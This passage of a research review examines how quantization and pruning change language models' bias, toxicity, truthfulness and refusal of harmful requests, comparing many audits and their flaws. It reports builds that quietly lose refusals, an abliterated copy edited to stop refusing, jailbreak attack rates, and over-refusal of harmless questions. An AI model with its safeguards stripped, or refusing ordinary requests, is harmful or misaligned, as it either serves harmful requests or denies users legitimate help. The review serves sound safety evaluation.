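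Rath and Maliakkal found a clear trend towards bias and Hua and colleagues did not, probably because the two studies collected answers to the same benchmark differently. Rath and Maliakkal let the models write their answers. The original models gave the right answer, "unknown", 76.4% of the time, and this fell to 63.1% at 3 bits. A model that is usually right has more room to get worse than to improve. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the models hardly ever chose "unknown", so a changed answer usually meant a switch from one person to another. These switches could increase or reduce bias, so they could offset each other.

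### A pruned model with a level average

Rath and Maliakkal used the same questions in a study of pruning, *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026). They used three methods to remove between 10% and 70% of the weights in the main layers of Gemma-2-9b, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first removes weights at random, and the second removes the smallest ones. The third, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products.

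Removing half of Phi-3.5-mini's weights with Wanda produced a result close to the pattern that this report is about. The rates below are the shares of stereotyped answers, so an increase means a loss of safety. The two averages are calculated from the category rates and the number of questions, and the shifts were calculated before rounding.

| Category | Questions | Original | Build | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
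| Age | 1,840 | 30.1% | 22.4% | −7.7 |
| Gender identity | 2,836 | 14.8% | 17.3% | +2.5 |
| Race | 3,440 | 7.9% | 10.8% | +2.9 |
| Religion | 600 | 10.6% | 9.0% | −1.6 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3,432 | 10.8% | 12.5% | +1.7 |
| **Average over categories** | | **14.8%** | **14.4%** | **−0.4** |
| **Average over questions** | 12,148 | **13.8%** | **14.5%** | **+0.6** |

A large improvement on age offsets losses in three other categories. The build appears slightly less biased than the original when scores are averaged over categories, but more biased when they are averaged over questions. Neither average shows that stereotyped answers about race rose by more than a third. With 3,440 questions, that increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

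The losses are still modest, and the other two models show how much the result depends on the model. In Gemma, the average over categories stayed at 6.5% after the same treatment, while religion worsened by 1.4 points and gender by 1.0. In Mistral, every category got worse and the average rose from 28.2% to 51.9%, so the average did not hide the losses. Perplexity rose by only 3.5%, so it gave little sign of them.

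People are also unlikely to download these pruned models. Rath and Maliakkal set individual weights to zero but still stored the zeros, so the files were no smaller and the models ran no faster. They did not test removing whole neurons or layers, which would save space.

They conclude that pruning is a categorically greater risk than quantization, but their own two studies, which allow a fairer comparison, gave mixed results. For Mistral, removing half the weights with Wanda produced new stereotypes on 41.1% of the eligible questions, against 17.7% for 3-bit quantization. For Phi-3.5-mini, quantization did more damage, at 21.1% against 7.9% for pruning. They base their conclusion on a result from severe pruning, in which 47–59% of previously unbiased questions became biased after Wanda removed 70% of the weights. They compare this with the study by Hua and colleagues, in which up to 21% of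 responses changed. These figures are not comparable, because the first counts only changes for the worse on questions the original model got right, while the second counts changes in both directions in a different dataset, mostly at 4 bits.

The pruning paper also wrongly cites Hua and colleagues' pooled shifts for short people (−1.1%) and men (+1.6%) as changes in overall bias scores.

### Stereotypes in free text, in eight languages

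Multiple-choice questions may miss stereotypes that appear when a model writes its own answers. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, asked compressed copies of Qwen3.6-27B open-ended questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a different developer, judged that about a quarter of the replies contained a stereotype. The same copies gave the unbiased answer about 97% of the time on BBQ and refused 98% of plainly harmful requests.

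The evidence that quantization increases bias is weaker than Ferrara's abstract suggests when it calls increased bias the "principal side effect". With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the share of replies containing stereotypes was roughly flat, at 23.8% for the 4-bit copy and 26.7% and 26.6% for two more heavily compressed copies. These figures don't include the 16-bit original. With a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, the share rose steadily, from 4.2% to 5.3% to 7.8%. But in a separate check on 160 replies, Qwen3-8B's labels had no correlation with those of two independent judges, which agreed with each other on 85% of the replies. An independent judge also found no biased content in 10 of the 48 replies from the 1-bit copy that Qwen3-8B had marked as stereotyped. Ferrara therefore treats the increase as provisional in the body of the paper.

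A second test, which had models continue a biased text, provides better support. The share of continuations that the independent judge rated as biased rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits, on about 960 prompts at each level, and the share also rose with the smaller judge. However, this result comes from one model. Hua and colleagues used prompts from the same collection on 50 builds and found large changes in both directions. Ferrara also screened five model families, and none changed by more than the margin of error between 8 and 2 bits.

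With Qwen3-8B as judge, the rate was higher at 1 bit than at 4 bits in all eight languages, which would indicate a general loss if that judge were reliable. The size of the loss can't be compared between languages, because the questions also differ in content and in the nationalities they concern. Ferrara's results therefore provide little evidence about whether one group loses while another gains. They are mainly useful for showing that a model can score well on multiple-choice bias questions and still produce stereotypes in free text.

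### From biased answers to refused requests

Hua and colleagues' results for Qwen 2.5 14B and the pruned Phi-3.5-mini show that compression can worsen a model's treatment of some groups while improving it for others. Wu and colleagues also found opposite shifts for men and women, as described in the previous section. The size of these changes varies widely by model, method and test, and 8-bit models usually change much less than models at 4 bits or below.

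None of these experiments tested whether compression affects refusals in the same way. A compressed model could become more willing to write malware or give instructions for self-harm while its overall refusal rate held steady. But BBQ tests whether a model recognises that a scene doesn't contain enough information, whereas a malware request tests whether it declines to provide something it can. Developers train models specifically to refuse such requests, and compression may affect that training differently from a model's tendency to guess about strangers.

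Two bias tests that reward similar behaviour can give very different results. SocialStigmaQA contains questions that require a decision about a person with a stigmatised condition, and the correct answer is often "can't tell". The models that Hua and colleagues tested gave that answer with near certainty, and fewer than 1% of their answers changed after quantization. BiasLens-Choices contains polarising questions with two biased options and a third that declines to choose. Its scores changed significantly more often than those of any other dataset, in up to 41% of cases. If results on one bias test predict results on another this poorly, neither test can reliably predict refusals in cyber or self-harm.

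Ferrara measured refusals, and the rate stayed at 98% in every compressed copy of Qwen3.6-27B. This is mildly reassuring, because with a rate that high and steady, the model can have stopped refusing at most about 2% of all the prompts. But the main results give only a single figure for all harmful requests. If the lost refusals were all in one category that made up 5% of the prompts, that category's refusal rate could have dropped by as much as 40 points.

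## Audits that compare refusal, bias, toxicity and truthfulness

Several studies have run more than one kind of test on the same compressed models and found that refusal, bias, toxicity and truthfulness often change separately, so a tester who measures one cannot reliably infer the others.

### Broken text that scores as harmless, or as harmful

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), one of two papers from that year that shaped this work, used the DecodingTrust benchmark. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) summarises its main findings as showing that quantization was generally safer than pruning, and that Llama 2 models kept or improved their fairness at 4 bits and above.

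The other study is by Xu and colleagues, who say Hong's group reported trustworthiness as an aggregated score. They wanted to see what such a score leaves out. They tested Llama 2 and Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, each in 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight sizes. They pruned between 10% and 60% of the weights with four methods, and also made 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

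The garbled output mentioned earlier, which scored as harmless, came from their toxicity tests. These tests give a model the start of a text that tends to prompt abusive continuations, then run an automatic classifier on what the model writes. If a damaged model continues a sentence about immigrants with "the of was and the" (an invented example), the classifier finds nothing abusive. In Llama-2-13B, perplexity rose sharply at 50% pruning, while the classifier rated a smaller share of continuations as disrespectful. The effect was strongest with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights.

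Multiple-choice bias tests are less prone to this error because the model has to pick an answer. Bias on these tests stayed the same or rose with the other three pruning methods.

Low toxicity did not guarantee low bias in uncompressed models either. Tülu 2 had almost no toxic output, but its uncompressed 13-billion-weight model scored 8.4 for bias on BBQ questions that include the information needed to answer them, compared with 7.2 for Llama 2 (lower is better). Quantization left toxicity and bias largely unchanged in both families, so the false improvement occurs mainly with heavy pruning.

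Al Hakim and colleagues ran into the opposite error. Their 8-bit SmoothQuant build of Gemma 7B, a Google model, produced only irrelevant or meaningless replies. On two sets of harmful requests, the classifiers counted every reply as a successful attack, so the attack success rates rose from 5% and 9% to 100%. The same build looked fairer than its original on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two sentences. Its score moved from 60.9% to 43.6%, closer to the ideal of 50%. Al Hakim and colleagues left this build out of their later analysis, which is reasonable because none of these scores shows how it would treat a user.

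### Nine builds with good quality and fewer refusals

Kadadekar made the broadest comparison of measures on the same builds, testing 51 combinations of model and format. The six models have between 1.2 and 7.6 billion weights and come from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families. Forty of the combinations are GGUF builds, including one baseline per model; five are AWQ and six are GPTQ. The baseline for the two largest models is an 8-bit build because Kadadekar did not run them at 16 bits.

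Each combination received 468 safety prompts: 100 plain harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreaks, 198 BBQ questions, and 50 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Another 735 prompts measured quality on ordinary tasks such as summarising and writing code. The main quality measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer.

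Kadadekar classes a build as a "hidden danger" if its quality is no more than 2 points below the baseline and its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. Nine of the 45 compressed builds meet both criteria, and seven of them use AWQ or GPTQ. Their refusal losses range from about 12 to 68 points.

Those losses were measured with a phrase matcher, which looks for about 15 typical refusal phrases. A language model also judged the replies, and its figures appear in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a self-published report from the project behind the paper. The report has not been peer-reviewed and contradicts itself in places. For example, some tables list the 7-billion-weight AWQ and GPTQ builds as untested, but the report gives results for them elsewhere. The last column below is calculated from the report's refusal rates.

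| Build | Change in quality | Change in refusal, phrase matcher | Change in refusal, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | not listed |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
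| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | not listed |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |

By the judge's labels, five of the nine builds still lose more than 20 points, and all five use AWQ or GPTQ. The two GGUF builds lose less than 4 points and would no longer meet the rule. The Mistral losses are hard to interpret because the phrase matcher misses contractions such as "I can't". It found refusals in 23.6% of the baseline's replies, while the judge found them in 91.3%. A tenth build, Mistral at Q2_K, narrowly missed the quality limit, and Kadadekar classes it as a near-hidden danger. It lost 11.4 points by phrase matching and 8.4 by the judge's labels.

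Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies, but no person checked the labels. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of the replies, ranging from 98.0% on BBQ to 73.8% on TruthfulQA, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds changed class. This makes an error by one judge less likely, but it doesn't validate the nine classifications, because the refusal losses behind them match the phrase matcher's figures.

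These results show that quality scores can hide a loss of refusals, but not that a safety average can hide a loss in one harm category. Kadadekar does not break the refusals down by type of harm. In the five clearest cases, the overall refusal rate fell by more than 20 points, so anyone who measured refusal would have seen the damage.

### AWQ and GPTQ against Q4_K_M

The same audit found a large difference between formats of similar size. These are the refusal rates according to the judge, for the four models with complete enough data.

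| Model | Original | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91.8% | 90.5% | 75.5% | 62.3% |
| Phi-2 | 70.0% | 72.7% | no build | 41.9% |

The difference in bits per weight can't explain the gap. Q4_K_M uses almost 5 bits and AWQ and GPTQ about 4, but Q3_K_S uses only about 3.5, and the refusal rates of its four builds ranged from 3.6 points below the original to 8.2 above it. Banterhearts concludes that nobody should use AWQ or GPTQ where safety matters.

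That conclusion is premature because the software also differed. The GGUF models ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in the Transformers library. The 16-bit baselines belong to the GGUF series. If the two programs presented the prompts differently, for instance by adding different markers around the user's message, this alone could have changed how often the models refused. Banterhearts states that the prompt templates were the same, but it does not report running the uncompressed originals in both programs, which would be a direct check.

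The quality scores also suggest a difference in set-up. Both 4-bit builds of Llama 3.2 1B scored about 8 points higher than the original on BERTScore and more than 25 points higher on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording of a reply matches a reference answer. Rounding a model's weights should not improve it this much. Banterhearts attributes the gain to the builds writing long, fluent answers to harmful requests instead of short refusals. However, the quality prompts were ordinary tasks, so compliance with harmful requests could not have raised these scores.

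Al Hakim and colleagues also tested AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 7B, which allows a partial check on the Banterhearts data. In that data, the two formats lowered the model's refusal rate, measured by phrase matching, by 14 and 19 points. In Al Hakim's tests, attack success rose by only 1.3 and 2.3 points on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, and by less than half a point on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939. The prompts and judges differed, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, but the small increases make it unlikely that either format destroys refusals in every model.

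Kadadekar's release procedure also rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds, Phi-2. The technical report attributes the rejection to an 11-point change in truthfulness. That change was an improvement, from 39% to 50% on 50 questions, so the case for treating the build as unsafe is weak.

### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Models often begin their refusals with the same few words. Kadadekar noticed that builds with large refusal losses also tended to vary these openings more and to write longer refusals, and turned this into a screening score called the Refusal Template Stability Index. It uses four features:

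- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the share whose opening occurs only once
- how evenly the refusals are spread over different openings
- the average length of a refusal

For each feature, the tester takes the size of the change between baseline and build and rescales it, so that the smallest change among all the builds counts as 0 and the largest as 1. Calling the four results *φ*₁ to *φ*₄, the score is

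score = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + *w*₃*φ*₃ + *w*₄*φ*₄

where each weight *w* is proportional to how strongly that feature correlated with refusal loss in the study. In the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the share of unique openings rose by 40.5, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. This gives a score of 0.43. Kadadekar treats anything below 0.10 as low risk and anything from 0.40 up as high.

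The screen put 23 of the 45 builds in the low-risk group, and none of the ten hidden or near-hidden dangers was among them. Because there were only ten such cases, the 95% interval for the screen's detection rate has a lower bound of 72%. The share of unique openings alone caught nine of the ten, and adding the other three features caught one more.

Kadadekar chose the screen's features, weights and cut-offs using the same 45 builds on which it succeeded. As a check, Kadadekar left out one build at a time, recalculated the weights from the other 44, and scored the one left out. The screen still caught all ten. But the data still included other builds of the same model each time, and the features and cut-offs did not change, so the check is weak evidence of how the screen would perform on a new model. Kadadekar acknowledges this and advises recalibrating the screen before using it elsewhere.

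Kadadekar tried to test the screen on outside data but found no suitable dataset. The nearest one contained replies from two different models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, instead of an original and its compressed copy. Vicuna refused none of the 100 prompts, so there was no refusal wording to measure, and the formula returned 0, the lowest possible risk. Kadadekar treats this result as missing data, but it also reveals a weakness in the screen. A compressed model that has stopped refusing altogether could also score 0, and a tester who didn't check the refusal rate could miss the problem.

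The screen can save little testing in any case, because it requires a build's replies to harmful prompts, and a tester who has those replies can measure the refusal rate directly.

### Would a combined safety score have hidden a loss?

Kadadekar reports the measures separately, but the tables in the technical report contain enough data to calculate a combined score. The table below averages, with equal weight, the changes in the refusal rate according to the judge, the share of unbiased answers on BBQ, and the share of correct answers on TruthfulQA. Positive figures are improvements.

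| Build | Refusal | Bias | Truthfulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | −44.3 | −20.7 | −5.0 | −23.3 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | −28.1 | −21.2 | −1.0 | −16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | −37.4 | −6.1 | −2.0 | −15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GPTQ | −29.5 | −5.6 | −7.0 | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | −21.8 | −17.7 | +10.0 | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −22.7 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AWQ | −16.4 | +2.5 | +9.0 | −1.6 |
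| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Q2_K | −8.9 | +5.0 | +10.0 | +2.0 |

The combined score would have revealed the losses in the first six builds, although it greatly understates the drop in refusals. It would have hidden the loss in the last two. The AWQ build of Qwen2.5 1.5B had a refusal rate on harmful requests 16.4 points lower than the original model's, but it would still have passed a release rule that allowed a 3-point drop in the combined score. The Q2_K build would have appeared safer than the original model by the combined score.

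The gains that cover these losses are probably noise. A 9-point gain in truthfulness amounts to four or five of the 50 questions, and Banterhearts estimates that the test can reliably detect only changes of about 28 points. Giving such a short test a third of the total weight lets random changes in a few answers offset the loss of 36 refusals. If every prompt counts equally instead, the combined score of the AWQ build drops by 5.7 points and fails the rule. The Q2_K build drops by 1.0 and still passes. (A quality check would have caught the AWQ build, whose BERTScore fell by 13.7 points.)

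The bias scores also depend on the scoring method. In the technical report, the judge's bias score for Phi-2 falls from 60.4% for the original model to 22.7% for the GPTQ build. This 37.7-point loss is much larger than the 21.2-point loss found by automatic answer matching.

The overall refusal rate may also hide a loss. By phrase matching, the Q2_K build of Phi-2 refused 55.0% of the 220 harmful prompts, compared with 58.6% for the original, a loss of only 8 refusals. But the technical report's analysis of refusal wording lists a 19-point drop for the same build. That analysis seems to cover only the 100 plain requests. If so, the build lost 19 refusals on those and gained 11 on the 120 jailbreaks, a rise of about 9 points. The small overall change would then hide a large loss on plain requests, though this split is by style of attack, not type of harm. The evidence is too uncertain to count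 as a finding, because it rests on the phrase matcher, and according to the judge the build's overall refusal rate rose by 9 points. Someone with access to the replies could investigate further.

### Losses in Korean and Arabic

Al Hakim and colleagues compared fairness and safety on the same builds in several languages. They tested Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits and with three 8-bit methods. Two of the 8-bit methods are dynamic, meaning they choose the scales for rounding the model's intermediate values while it runs. The third, SmoothQuant, is static and fixes these scales in advance.

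The abstract claims that quantization "consistently degrades fairness and safety", but the fairness results are much more mixed. On a multilingual version of BBQ (English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish), the bias score, which can run from −1 to 1, changed by at most 0.013 in every build except the broken Gemma one. All five Qwen builds improved on the main score of StereoSet, another test of stereotypes, and four of the five Llama builds improved slightly on English CrowS-Pairs. The largest fairness loss in a working build was in Gemma with AWQ, whose score fell from 0.487 to 0.412 on a test of whether a model wrongly labels comments about particular groups as toxic. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the original model was already close to chance.

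The safety measures also gave conflicting results. The GPTQ build of Llama answered only 34.7% of SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions correctly, down from 76.5%, but its attack success rates on Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI rose by only 0.6 and 1.3 points. The build had apparently lost its ability to choose the right answers to safety questions, but it still refused nearly as many harmful requests as before.

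The clearest losses were outside English. MultiJail is a set of harmful requests translated into several languages, and a language model labelled each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid. The table gives the share of safe replies for the original model and the change in that share for each compressed build. The last column is for a repaired AWQ build, which the next part explains.

| Model | Language | Original | GPTQ | AWQ | Repaired AWQ |
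|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | English | 92.9% | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| | Korean | 50.9% | −7.0 | −5.6 | +3.6 |
| | Arabic | 57.1% | −1.4 | −1.2 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 83.3% | −4.6 | −2.6 | +7.0 |
| | Korean | 15.2% | −8.4 | −5.6 | +50.9 |
| | Arabic | 31.9% | −16.5 | −7.2 | +57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 87.1% | −0.1 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| | Korean | 81.3% | −6.8 | −1.1 | +8.8 |
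| | Arabic | 81.4% | −9.1 | −3.8 | +7.7 |

For Qwen with GPTQ, the share of safe replies fell by 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic, but a test in English alone would have shown no change. For Gemma with GPTQ, the share fell by 7 points in Korean, but the average over the three languages fell by only 2.6. The Gemma result is the best example in these audits of a safety average that understates a loss in one part of the test.

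However, a lower share of safe replies doesn't necessarily mean that harmful replies increased. Invalid replies don't count as safe either, and 4-bit rounding may have made the models' Korean and Arabic less coherent. The main results don't include the share of unsafe replies in each language, which would show whether harmful replies increased.

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic methods are more stable than static ones. But both of their dynamic methods use 8 bits, while the static methods GPTQ and AWQ use 4. SmoothQuant, a static method that uses 8 bits, did almost as well as the dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen, so the number of bits may explain most of the difference.

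### Protecting the weights that matter for safety

To prevent such losses, Al Hakim and colleagues keep some weights at 16 bits and round only the rest. They choose them by sensitivity. For each weight, they calculate how strongly a small change would affect the model's error on a set of examples, square this figure, and average it over the examples. They do this with stereotyped sentence pairs for fairness, with AdvBench for safety, and with ordinary text and instructions for general ability. A weight's score is then

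(*fairness* − *β* × *general*₁) + (*safety* − *β* × *general*₂)

where *general*₁ comes from Wikipedia text, *general*₂ from ordinary instructions, and *β* sets how much general sensitivity counts against a weight. With *β* = 1, a weight with sensitivities of 0.2 for fairness, 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for both general sets would score 0.9. One with 0.5 for fairness, 0.5 for safety and 0.8 for both general sets would score −0.6. The method therefore favours weights that matter more for fairness and safety than for everything else.

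The main experiment kept the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounded the other 40% to 4 bits with AWQ. The repaired model therefore averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, which makes it about 70% of the original's size, compared with 25% for plain AWQ. An 8-bit model is smaller than the repaired model, and the study's 8-bit methods already stayed fairly close to the originals.

On fairness, the repair cut Gemma's drop on the toxic-comment test from 0.074 to 0.010. It also gave all three models higher main StereoSet scores than plain AWQ did. But it reversed part of AWQ's improvement on CrowS-Pairs, in English for Llama and in French for Qwen. In a few cases, the repaired model also did slightly worse on the multilingual BBQ test.

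The safety results were stronger. The repaired builds had lower attack success rates than plain AWQ on Do-Not-Answer for all three models, and on HEx-PHI for Llama and Qwen. Gemma got slightly worse on HEx-PHI and on the English part of MultiJail, and Llama lost another 0.2 points on SafetyBench. In Korean and Arabic, every repaired model did better than both its plain AWQ version and its original.

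Restored precision alone can't explain some of these gains. Keeping weights at their original precision should bring a build closer to the original model, but the repaired Llama gave safe replies to 66% of the Korean requests and 89% of the Arabic ones, compared with 15% and 32% for the original. The repaired model may refuse more requests of every kind. Al Hakim and colleagues found that it followed ordinary instructions about as well as before, but they did not test for over-refusal, so they can't rule this out.

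They also tried keeping fewer weights at 16 bits. With 20% kept, or 6.4 bits per weight on average, Llama's attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer was 4.8%, still below the original model's 6.1%, but its SafetyBench accuracy was 2.7 points lower. In the same setting, they compared their scoring rule with SNIP, an older way of ranking weights by importance. Their rule did better on both fairness tests, but which repair looked safer depended on the set of harmful requests. On HEx-PHI, attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time with their rule and 9.3% with SNIP, while on Do-Not-Answer the rates were 4.8% and 3.4%.

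## Refusal by harm category, including cyber and self-harm

Four studies come closest to testing whether compression weakens refusals in one harm category more than in others, but their results don't give separate refusal rates for cyber, self-harm, hate or weapons. None reports a compressed model that kept its average refusal rate while refusing far fewer cyber or self-harm requests. Without separate rates, that effect is untested in these studies, not ruled out.

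*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) used prompts sorted into 14 safety scenarios. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often quantized models fulfil harmful requests, then tried to repair the models. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) quantized the stored attention values of eleven models, but not the weights. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) removed whole layers from four small models.

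| Study and test | Prompts | Harm categories | Scores by category | Significance test by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharinaev and colleagues, written replies | 2,800 and 1,067 | 14 scenarios | No | No |
| Kharinaev and colleagues, multiple choice | 11,435 | 7 | Yes, but for accuracy | No |
| Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, own prompts | 63 | 3, mostly by type of request | Yes | No |
| Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, AdvBench and HarmBench | 840 | Not used | No | No |
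| Chen and colleagues, AdvBench | 520 | Not used | Not in the main results | No |
| Dhoka and colleagues, XSTest | 100 harmful | Not used | No | No |

Kadadekar's audit, which found large refusal losses in some AWQ and GPTQ builds, did not separate types of harm either.

### Fourteen scenarios and one score

Kharinaev and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with four methods. They used AWQ and QUIK to make 4-bit versions, though QUIK keeps the most sensitive weights at 16 bits. QuIP# and AQLM replace small groups of weights with the closest pattern from a stored table, which lets them go down to 2 bits.

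The English part of their first test set, XSafety, has 200 prompts for each of the 14 scenarios. To make a harder set, they asked GPT-4o ten times how likely it would be to deflect each prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. They dropped prompts that averaged below 50 and removed poorly worded ones by hand. The remaining 1,067 prompts make up OpenSafetyMini.

Five linguists labelled the replies of four Llama models to this harder set as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or error. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.623 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). A language model, Gemma 2 27B, judged every build's replies, using a separate definition of harm for each scenario. It matched the human labels on 92% of the examples where the linguists agreed, and is probably less accurate on those where they disagreed.

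These are the judge's figures for the share of safe replies on OpenSafetyMini, over all scenarios together.

| Build | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

Most of these builds lost enough safe replies to lower the average noticeably. The QUIK build of Llama is the exception. Its score was almost unchanged by the linguists' labels too, at 90.6% before compression and 90.8% after. A breakdown by scenario would be most useful for this build, but Kharinaev and colleagues publish only the pooled score.

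The build's overall score matched the original's, but this does not rule out large losses in particular scenarios. By the linguists' labels, about 100 of the original's replies were not safe, so the build could have gained up to 100 safe replies and lost the same number elsewhere. The 14 scenarios average 76 prompts each, so in principle the build could have lost every safe reply in one of them and still matched the original, although nothing suggests that it did.

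In the 2-bit QuIP# build of Llama, the share of replies that the linguists rated safe fell by 11.8 points. Unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points and errors, meaning gibberish or repeated text, rose by 5.6, so nearly half of the drop in safe replies came from incoherent output.

Even a full breakdown would not give a figure for cyber, because examples of it fall under more than one category. In the instructions to the linguists, advice on hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi is an example of criminal content, while advice on finding out a friend's password is an example of privacy invasion. Self-harm comes closer to having its own category. The mental health scenario covers encouragement of suicide, but also replies that cause panic or anxiety.

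### Category scores that don't measure refusal

Kharinaev and colleagues publish category scores for SafetyBench, a test of 11,435 multiple-choice questions that Al Hakim and colleagues also used. The test never requires the model to refuse anything. The model sees five solved examples before each question, and its answer is the option it gives the highest score.

The table compares the original Llama with its QUIK build and an "abliterated" copy, edited to stop it refusing. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with the change from the original in brackets.

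| Category | Original | QUIK, 4-bit | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and morality | 79.4 | 75.3 (−4.1) | 69.7 (−9.7) |
| Illegal activities | 46.4 | 64.5 (+18.1) | 70.5 (+24.1) |
| Mental health | 87.0 | 83.0 (−4.0) | 81.5 (−5.5) |
| Offensiveness | 75.0 | 73.6 (−1.4) | 75.2 (+0.2) |
| Physical health | 83.9 | 80.6 (−3.3) | 76.4 (−7.5) |
| Privacy and property | 84.5 | 78.9 (−5.6) | 79.8 (−4.7) |
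| Unfairness and bias | 68.9 | 70.9 (+2.0) | 68.5 (−0.4) |
| **Average** | **73.9** | **74.6 (+0.7)** | **73.9 (0.0)** |

In the QUIK column, five of the seven categories got worse, but a large gain on illegal activities more than made up for the losses. The categories average about 1,630 questions each, so the 5.6-point drop in privacy is unlikely to be due to chance, though Kharinaev and colleagues report no significance tests.

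Multiple-choice scores can't stand in for evidence about refusals, as the last column shows. The abliterated copy has the same average as the original, yet the linguists rated only 58.7% of its written replies as safe, against 90.6% for the original. Its category scores changed in much the same way as those of the QUIK build, which still gave safe replies as often as before. A tester could not have told from the multiple-choice scores alone which of the two models had stopped refusing.

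The results for Mistral provide no evidence that certain categories are always weak. With AWQ, Mistral's average barely changed and no category shifted by more than 1.6 points. With QUIK, its score on illegal activities fell by 16.3 points, while Llama's rose by 18.1.

### Forty refusals lost and forty gained

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou provide the best evidence that an average can stay level while many individual refusals change. They tested eleven models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 1,894 prompts. Of these prompts, 541 check whether a model follows formatting instructions and 250 are harmless questions from XSTest. Most of the rest are harmful requests, including 520 from AdvBench and 320 from HarmBench.

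The judge was WildGuard, a language model trained to detect refusals. Two people labelled 200 replies without knowing which model had written them, and WildGuard's labels matched their final labels for 94% of the replies.

The main measure is the share of the original's refusals that the build turns into compliance:

lost refusals = requests refused by the original and fulfilled by the build ÷ requests refused by the original

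For Mistral-7B with 4-bit attention values, this share was 15.2% on AdvBench, while perplexity was only 1.03 times the original's. In the abstract of the conference version, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou write that the model "sheds" 15.2% of its refusals. The refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, because the build also newly refused some requests, which the formula ignores. Readers of the abstract could easily think the rate fell by about 15.2%.

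The published rates and prompt counts are enough to work out both directions.

| Model and test | Refused by original | Lost | Gained | Refused by build | Shift in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit, AdvBench | 328 | 50 | 44 | 322 | −1.2 |
| Mistral-7B, 3-bit, AdvBench | 328 | 56 | 58 | 330 | +0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4-bit, AdvBench | 378 | 40 | 40 | 378 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit, HarmBench | 209 | 25 | 61 | 245 | +11.3 |

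Mixtral's refusal rate did not change after compression, although the compressed model fulfilled 40 harmful requests that the original had refused. Llama's refusal rate rose by 11 points, but it also fulfilled 25 harmful requests that the original had refused. The same Llama build refused 30.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 7.6%, so its higher refusal rate is not a sign of better judgement.

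Some of the changed labels are probably mistakes by WildGuard, which disagreed with the human labels on 12 of the 200 replies. But Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou got 15.5% when they recalculated Mistral's 15.2% from human labels, so such mistakes don't seem to explain the lost refusals.

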